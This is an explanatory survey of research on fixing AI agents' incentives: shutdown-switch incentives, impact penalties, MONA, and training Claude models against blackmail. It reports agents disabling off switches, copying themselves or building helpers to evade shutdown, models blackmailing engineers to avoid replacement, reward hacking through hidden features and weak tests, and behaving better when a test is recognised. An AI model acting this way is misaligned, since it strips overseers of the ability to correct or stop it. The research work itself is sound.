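*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are sets of points joined by arrows, with no loops. One point stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (its score), and the rest for other variables. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second, while an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

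An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if controlling that variable is a means of changing the agent's score. The test is whether the score would change if the agent could change the variable without any of its action's other effects. In the switch example, an agent that disables the switch scores 9. If it still took that action and lost 1 point for it, but shutdown happened as often as if it had left the switch alone, it would score 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. Since 6 differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over shutdown. Formally, the incentive exists if this difference appears under every optimal policy, meaning every way of choosing actions that achieves the highest expected score.

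Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive over a variable X exactly when it contains a path

decision → ... → X → ... → utility.

If there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. A path means that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual ones may not, so the diagram is better at ruling incentives out than at proving that they exist. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intentions separately and finds that they share these graphical criteria, so an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that gives it no way to raise its score.

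A simple diagram of the switch example has three paths of interest:

- decision → switch → shutdown → score
- decision → operator → shutdown → score
- decision → computing power → score

Disabling the switch and persuading the operator share a cause because both paths end with the arrow from shutdown to score. Gathering computing power doesn't use that arrow. The effect of a fix depends on which arrow it removes:

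| Arrow removed | No longer worth controlling | May still be worth controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Decision → switch | Switch | Operator, shutdown, computing power |
| Shutdown → score | Switch, operator, shutdown | Computing power |

Putting the switch out of the agent's reach is a patch that removes the arrow from decision to switch. A more general solution is to give the agent 10 points whether or not it is shut down, which removes the arrow from shutdown to score. The table is correct only if the diagram is complete. If the operator also grades the agent's work, another path runs from the operator to the score, and the agent may still have a reason to persuade the operator.

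Diagrams also show why penalties make poor general fixes. The 5-point fine for disabling the switch adds an arrow from the switch to the score without removing any others, which gives the agent a reason to control whatever triggers the fine. An agent with a faulty switch may therefore delay the repair.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make users more predictable. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it would still have an incentive to choose posts the user was likely to want. The separate model must predict the clicks each post would get on its own. If it were trained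 on users whose opinions earlier posts had changed, its predictions would again reward the system for manipulating users.

### Path-specific objectives

Designers can't always remove the effect an arrow represents, but they can leave it out when they calculate the agent's reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this idea for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, for which rewards are hard to specify and which an agent could easily do harm by manipulating. A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, designers estimate what would have happened to the delicate part if the agent had taken some default action, and score the agent's real action as if that had happened.

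In the paper's simplest demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and scores 10. With a path-specific objective, the designers score every action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way, so it still responds to where the person is even though it ignores opportunities to move them.

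In the switch example, designers could calculate every score with a 0.3 chance of shutdown, whatever the agent does. This closely resembles causal indifference, in which an agent plans as if it couldn't affect the button. Leaving the switch alone still scores 7. Disabling the switch and persuading the operator both fall from 9 to 6, distracting the operator falls from 8.5 to 5.5, and locking the control room falls from 7.5 to 4.5. The designers don't have to list any of these options or work out how much reward to give the agent for shutdown.

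But finishing the task from a copy on another machine is still worth 8. If "shutdown" in the diagram means only that the original machine stops, the copy can reach the score by a path that bypasses shutdown. If shutdown also stops every copy, this option falls to 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. So one fix can remove either four or all five of the profitable manoeuvres, depending on how the designers define shutdown.

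Removing an incentive to control something doesn't protect it from accidents. Suppose the agent could finish faster, and gain half a point, by rerouting a cable that also powers the switch. Rerouting would score 7.5 under the path-specific objective, so the agent would do it and disable the switch as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm.

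In a simulated recommender, users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy and with less than 15% extra training time. They did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

Farquhar and colleagues show that the method generalises six earlier proposals, some meant to stop agents from tampering with rewards and others to stop them from manipulating users. In each of these failures, the agent gains by changing something its designers wanted it to leave alone, even though they look quite different.

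### Drawing the diagram for a language model

All of this depends on having the right diagram. Everitt and colleagues note that designers must know the causal relationships, that changing relationships are hard to represent in a diagram, and that diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. Suppose the designer gives the agent 9 points for shutdown instead of 10. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 points and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The diagram still contains a path through shutdown, because an agent that could prevent shutdown without losing any points would score 10. It can't show that preventing shutdown adds only 0.3 points on average and that disabling the switch subtracts 1.

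Path-specific objectives require more of designers, who have to decide what counts as delicate, partly an ethical choice, and observe the delicate part, which is difficult for beliefs. They also need to know what would have happened under a different action. Over several steps, they can learn this from a simulation but not from experiments alone.

When a program has a written reward, its design determines many of the arrows in the diagram. Developers of a language model know how they calculated rewards in training, but they don't know what goal, if any, the model acquired. A diagram drawn from the training reward shows what an optimal agent would have reason to do to get that reward, but the model may be far from optimal and may pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. It is also not obvious which variables to include. A model that works in an office through email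 and code can affect people, files, logs and other models, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality".

Developers can still treat a rough diagram as a hypothesis and test it by changing one suspected cause at a time. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they replaced deletion with a restricted mode. Resistance in which agents cited their own fate fell, but resistance in which they cited the task did not, which suggests at least two causes. If both had fallen, they might have shared a cause, or the change might have made the agents more passive in general. A good test would therefore include ordinary tasks on which the agents' behaviour should stay the same.

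## General fixes in formal models: penalising impact and shortening the horizon

When several failures share a cause, developers can try to fix them together by removing it. Some of the first detailed proposals for this dealt with side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption. They all arise because the goal covers one part of the world and gives no value to the rest.

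Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects may resemble one another more than tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. A single penalty for changing the environment might therefore replace a long list of prohibitions and carry over between tasks. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

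### Two ways to measure impact

To build such a penalty, designers have to define what counts as a change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split this into two choices in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*: the baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with, and a measure of how far the present state is from it. The agent receives its task reward minus this distance times a number that sets the penalty's strength. A penalty, unlike a ban, lets the agent break eggs for an omelette, which earns a large reward, while deterring it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

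A simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability counts lost options instead:

distance = average over all states s of max[R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0]

R(x, s) is the reachability of state s from state x. It is 1 if the world is already in state s, 0 if the agent can never get there, and otherwise a value in between that falls with each step needed. Suppose a room has ten vases that nobody can mend. If we ignore the number of steps, breaking one vase puts half of all arrangements out of reach, for a distance of 0.5, and breaking two raises it to 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage, but each vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest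 giving more weight to the states people most want to keep available, which might correct this.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a broader measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

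new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

Here R is the task reward, a is an action in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Random auxiliary goals can help because breaking a factory's equipment makes most goals there harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designer forgot to specify.

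In the switch example, suppose the agent has three auxiliary goals worth 10, 10 and 20 points, which it can achieve only while it is on. If it does nothing, the 30% chance of shutdown reduces their values to 7, 7 and 14. Disabling the switch raises them to 10, 10 and 20. The penalty is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12, the scale is 28, and 12 ÷ 28 is about 0.43. With λ = 5, the value of disabling the switch falls by about 2.1 points, from 9 to 6.9. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 7, assuming that ordinary work doesn't affect the auxiliary values. Persuading the operator, distracting the operator and locking the control room change the auxiliary values by the same amount, so these actions fall to 6.9, 6.4 and 5.4 without the designer having to list any of them.

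Unlike path-specific objectives, the penalty also covers accidents. Suppose the agent reroutes the cable that powers the switch in order to finish faster. Without a penalty it scores 10.5, because it gains half a point and also can't be switched off. With λ = 5 this option still scores 8.4, so the agent would take it. The designer would need a λ above about 8.2, so the right strength depends on the largest gain that such an option will offer the agent.

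### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and found that a badly chosen baseline can cause bad behaviour. The obvious baseline is the state of the world at the start. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so an agent with this baseline gains by taking the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0.

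A second option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer then eats in both cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the agent earns reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. Under several versions of the penalty, agents therefore collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

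Turner and colleagues compare each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it eventually breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

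The same flaw weakens protection for an off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, future points lose 0.4% of their value per step, and shutdown is two steps away. The goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step first. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, even though the agent would lose almost all of the 250 if it were shut down.

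The repair is to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each option and compare the results. This requires a model of the environment, and doing nothing can itself be dangerous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. An agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Amodei and colleagues had raised a similar worry about a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Designers can use a safer default, such as following the road, but they have to define one for each kind of task, which makes the fix less general.

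### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds. The possible side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. An agent with no penalty achieved the best outcome in two gridworlds, an agent with relative reachability in three, and an agent with full attainable utility preservation in all five. Every version of attainable utility preservation that used a different baseline or penalised only losses failed in at least one. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used the same baseline and penalised any change, so the tests mostly support those two design choices.

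Penalising gains as well as losses matters most for the off switch. An agent that disables its switch becomes better able to pursue its auxiliary goals, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage it from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline, but they note that the pattern doesn't hold in another test, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Penalising gains also discourages useful changes, such as removing a faulty switch when the operator orders it.

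In these gridworlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and the reward for success, 1 − λ, was negative.

SafeLife, a game that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has billions of states, while gridworlds have only dozens. Its cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and the agent earns reward for building some patterns or clearing others. The agent can also destroy green patterns without changing its reward. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that both penalties needed more research before they would work in large, changing environments.

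Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress images of the game into one number and used that number as the goal, which gave the agent no direct information about which patterns mattered. They compared it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

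| Task | Side effects relative to no penalty | Reward relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Clear patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues also tried penalising every difference from the starting state. This penalty caused fewer side effects than their method on two of the three tasks without random new cells, but the agent usually earned no reward on the task with random new cells.

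These are good results for a goal with so little information, but Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they used in training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

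### Impact penalties for language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents. It identifies three problems with the original: designers have to calculate the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller models, that rate each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' ratings of an action and of a cautious default.

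The system adjusts λ as it runs:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η controls the speed of adjustment. If α is 0.10 and η is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The penalty therefore stays level on average when one step in ten contains such a violation.

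Overman and Bayati tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which unethical choices can earn points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5, close to the 35 earned by always choosing the safest option.

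This version is more practical but less general. Overseers who rate five kinds of misconduct may miss others, whereas random auxiliary goals don't depend on anyone's view of what matters. Overman and Bayati also warn that a method for controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Aran Nayebi's design for a corrigible agent uses another variant that measures impact through the agent's beliefs.

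### The helper-agent objection

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent could exploit this by building a helper to do its task and then doing nothing forever. The agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing, and the helper's goal doesn't include a penalty. In the switch example, the helper is the copy on another machine, and having it finish the task is worth 8 points. The original still has a 30% chance of shutdown, so its auxiliary values stay at 7, 7 and 14 and it incurs no penalty. The agent therefore prefers this option to leaving everything alone, which is worth 7.

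Building a helper is itself a large impact if the helper would pursue any goal the agent gave it, because the agent could then achieve more. But a helper that works only on the original task does nothing for the auxiliary goals, so the agent is penalised less for building a helper that nobody can redirect. In an appendix, Armstrong adds that a powerful helper has many ways to hold the agent's expected auxiliary rewards fixed and so keep the penalty very low. He thinks the same approach would work against the inaction baseline, although it might be easier or harder there.

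Defenders can also argue that the agent has to build the helper step by step, and any step might trigger the penalty. Armstrong knows of ways round this only in some situations, but he argues that, without a proof that it is impossible, people should expect a superintelligent agent to find one in most. His argument doesn't show that current agents would find one, but a fix meant to hold against agents cleverer than its designers needs something like that proof.

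Turner responds that existing formulas only approximate the idea behind them, which is to penalise an agent for changes in its power. A better formula would have to count a helper's abilities as the agent's own whenever the helper serves the agent's goal, even if the agent can no longer give it orders.

### Shortening the horizon with MONA

Impact penalties depend on what an action does to the world. Another approach limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses this approach against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps.

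Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA instead favours actions that maximise

reward now + approval now,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look promising to the overseer.

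Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct. The program will later earn 1 point on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the easy tests with 2 points in total and the thorough tests with 1.6. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn only the 1 point for being correct, so training does not favour the easy ones.

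Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. If the agent disables the switch in one step and finishes the task in a later one, disabling the switch loses a point now and earns nothing until then, so training won't reward it unless the overseer approves. The same is true of building a copy. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action look good.

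The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote tests and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write simple tests and poor programs. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs, according to separate high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions.** The same model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
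- **Blocking a camera.** In a gridworld, the agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. Agents trained with MONA pushed in one.

In the first two environments, both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from the horizon rather than better supervision. However, both environments had only two steps, and in the first, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its code. Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, were inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

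Multi-step hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model complete each decision, and used the result as approval for the rewritten application. The model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality, now to the frozen copy. An overseer who wants more accurate approval will be tempted to check what happens next, but doing so restores the incentive MONA removes.

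MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding environment, for example, a model can write a program that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and deal with single-step hacks another way.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. How much performance is lost depends on the overseer's foresight. With perfect approval, MONA finds an optimal policy, and if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In the camera environment, noisier approval made the agent need a longer horizon to perform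 well.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the agents of the time and recommended better monitoring and patching instead. They list four requirements for patching: the overseer must notice the bad behaviour, the designers must be able to fix it without breaking the agent, they must be able to replace the agent, and all this must happen before serious harm occurs. MONA becomes worth its drawbacks when one of these requirements is not met, especially the first.

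### Making novelty unattractive

MONA relies on an overseer to judge each step. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that acts alone most of the time but hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, a new scheme could improve the agent's rewards only slightly, and the agent believes it could lead to a large loss.

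If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected average reward is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

The mentor takes over when the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough. The mentor also takes over at random, though less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it. The chance of starting one of these random periods is 1% at the millionth step.

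Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. For their safety result, let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise some event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. This removes the incentive for a family of unprecedented actions, including reward hacks and catastrophes that nobody has listed. The agent also plans as if the mentor will never take over, so it has no direct reason to prevent the mentor from doing so.

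For the guarantee to hold, L must double with each additional bit needed to describe an event. A catastrophe that takes 1,000 bits to define would need an L of at least 2^1000, and an agent with an L that large might hand over control at almost any novelty. It would also avoid beneficial actions that its mentors had never taken. The exact agent cannot be computed, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. They also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentor might be unable to stop. This is close to Armstrong's objection. However, building a successor would also be novel at first, so the agent should avoid it if it is simple enough to describe and no mentor has done it.

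### Coverage and cost

| General fix | What it can prevent | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | Unlisted side effects and many ways of avoiding shutdown | Harm that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged, such as harm by a helper | Useful changes to the world, and sometimes the whole task |
| MONA | Reward hacks that need several steps | Single-step hacks and manipulation of the overseer | Good plans that the overseer can't recognise |
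| Golden Handcuffs | Easily described harms that no mentor has caused | Harms that are complex or that mentors have already caused | Beneficial novelty, and there is no practical version yet |

MONA has the best evidence that it prevents the failures it targets, because it worked on language models without extra supervision, although only in very short tasks. Impact penalties cover a wider range of failures but are easier to get wrong. If a designer leaves an item off a list of prohibitions, the agent can still do only that one thing, whereas the wrong baseline may lead the agent to do harm it had no reason to do before, such as taking a customer's sushi.

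## Targeted training against broad principles in language models

Impact penalties and MONA change how designers calculate an agent's reward. Developers of language models can also change behaviour by choosing which texts a model learns from. They can patch a specific problem by training the model on examples of the situation in which it misbehaved, or make a more general fix by teaching it principles. To check whether the training generalises, they need a held-out evaluation, a test unlike the training data.

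### Five traits or one principle

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches directly. In constitutional AI, a model does much of the work of human raters by judging answers against written principles. One model writes two answers to a question, and another picks the one that better fits a principle. A preference model learns from many such choices to score answers, and its scores can then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

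Kundu and colleagues targeted five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a preference for risk, and insistence on having one's own identity. They wrote four principles against each trait for the targeted version, and nine variations on "do what's best for humanity" for the general version. One of their general preference models was trained on the same questions and answers as the targeted one, so only the principles differed.

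On nine sets of questions about these traits and related ones, the general models did slightly worse on average than the targeted one. They were weakest on identity, where they preferred the safer answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general principles worked only at 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), whereas a targeted model with 52 billion could already deal fairly well with stated desires for survival and power.

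On 500 pairs of answers to ordinary harmful requests, which fell outside the chosen traits, the general models picked the harmless answer more often than the targeted model did. The general model with the most varied questions even beat a model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues then used this model, with added examples of helpfulness, to train an assistant. Human raters found the assistant nearly as harmless as one trained specifically against harmful content, and it expressed less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness examples, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps.

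These assistants stopped expressing almost any preferences, including on immigration, so some of the fall in power-seeking statements may reflect a general reluctance to hold opinions. The experiment also measured what models said about themselves, not their behavior. Kundu and colleagues kept both kinds of principle, because a general one shortens the list of prohibitions while detailed ones give finer control over particular harms. They also saw a drawback in very short constitutions, which leave an opaque model to decide what is good for humanity.

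### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

Later experiments measured models' actions. In 2025, researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to remove this behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues first considered whether training might have accidentally rewarded behaviour such as blackmail, or whether the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills. Neither explanation fitted well, because models became better behaved during further reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the blackmail scenario the model read and sent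 emails on its own. They think that in a situation safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on expectations from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The obvious patch was to train on scenarios similar to the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, training on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right action in a very similar situation.

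They had much more success by improving the reasons in the examples. They told the model that wrote the transcripts to think about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted this instruction before training. The resulting transcripts discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on them reduced the rate of misaligned actions to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

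In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma instead of the AI and asks for advice. In one example, the head of computer security for a power grid wants automated defences to take larger actions without waiting for human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but says people who know the grid should set the limit. The table gives the amounts of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

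| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More test-like scenarios with better reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

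Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest test-like dataset, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best overall score on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, which is stronger evidence that the lesson generalised.

The bottom row shows that training in a different setting was not enough by itself. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without that step, training on the advice hardly helped, so the quality of the reasoning mattered at least as much as how different the training setting was from the test.

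The advice was also closer to the test than it looks. Its developers generated the dilemmas from a description of their worry that a model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. In many of the dilemmas, the user could reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight. Training on this advice is therefore a general fix for one family of failures, and its success does not show that good advice on any subject would have stopped the blackmail.

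### How a patch can spoil the test

A developer can't try every situation a model will meet, so a test is useful only if behaviour on it indicates behaviour elsewhere. Training the model on close copies of the test makes the test a less reliable indicator.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all situations, whether or not they resemble a developer's test, so the test results initially reflect how often it misbehaves elsewhere. Targeted training reduces the rate to 1% in test-like situations but only to 18% in others. Broad training reduces it to 3% in both. In 100 test runs, the developer would expect one failure from the model with targeted training and three from the model with broad training. The developer might therefore release the model with targeted training, even though it is six times as likely to misbehave in situations unlike the test.

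Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. In their experiments, training on data resembling the test also reduced failures on the test but not on the broader automated measures. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

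Sonnet 4.5's good score seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signals of being evaluated. This doesn't show that the targeted training taught it to recognise the test, since models can learn to do this in other ways.

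Tests can become less reliable even if nobody trains on them, though more slowly. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before the original blackmail study came out, so those models could not have learned about the scenario from published accounts, but later models may have. Developers who compare dozens of datasets and keep whichever does best on one test also fit their methods to that test, though less directly than by training on it. They need some tests that play no part in choosing the training data.

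Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for some narrow faults, such as weakness to a specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). If the test covers nearly every form of the fault, a model that scores well is unlikely to still have it. They treated blackmail differently because they saw it as a symptom of a much broader failure.

### Constitutions and stories

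Besides training Claude on examples of advice, Kutasov and colleagues tried teaching it the content of its constitution before training it to act as an assistant. They generated documents about the constitution resembling blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In experiments that started from models at an earlier stage of training, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

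Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation, with narration that explained its decisions and described it setting boundaries or staying calm. None were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological details mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

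This approach needed far more text than the advice did. One mixture contained more than 300 million tokens and still left a blackmail rate of 25%. However, the improvement survived later reinforcement learning and combined well with the other methods. Models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, which suggests that they had learned about a character without fully adopting it.

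A simpler kind of variety also helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use and more complicated background instructions to their ordinary safety chats, but kept the users' requests the same. This made the model improve faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, which fits the idea that the original safety training had been too uniform.

### Teaching a model which lesson to draw

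Reading about principles may change what a model learns from examples of good behaviour, because the examples alone can fit more than one rule. In the earlier case, the penalties for disabling a switch and for persuading its operator both fitted either of two rules, only one of which covered copies on other machines.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that explaining a preference to a model in different ways can change how the model generalises from it. A model spec is a document that sets out intended behaviour, like Claude's constitution. During midtraining, which comes between a model's initial training on general text and its training as an assistant, Li and colleagues gave two copies of a small model different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American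 things. Both copies then trained on identical chats that expressed those preferences, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

They then applied the method to AI agents that learn they may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent it. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After reading documents about the spec, the models trained on simple conversations that followed it. The comparison method skipped the documents but trained on conversations that included explicit reasoning:

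| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Spec documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the results in the last column. But when Li and colleagues trained on as many as 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misalignment fell to nearly zero with or without the documents. With many good examples, the documents may add little that this test can detect.

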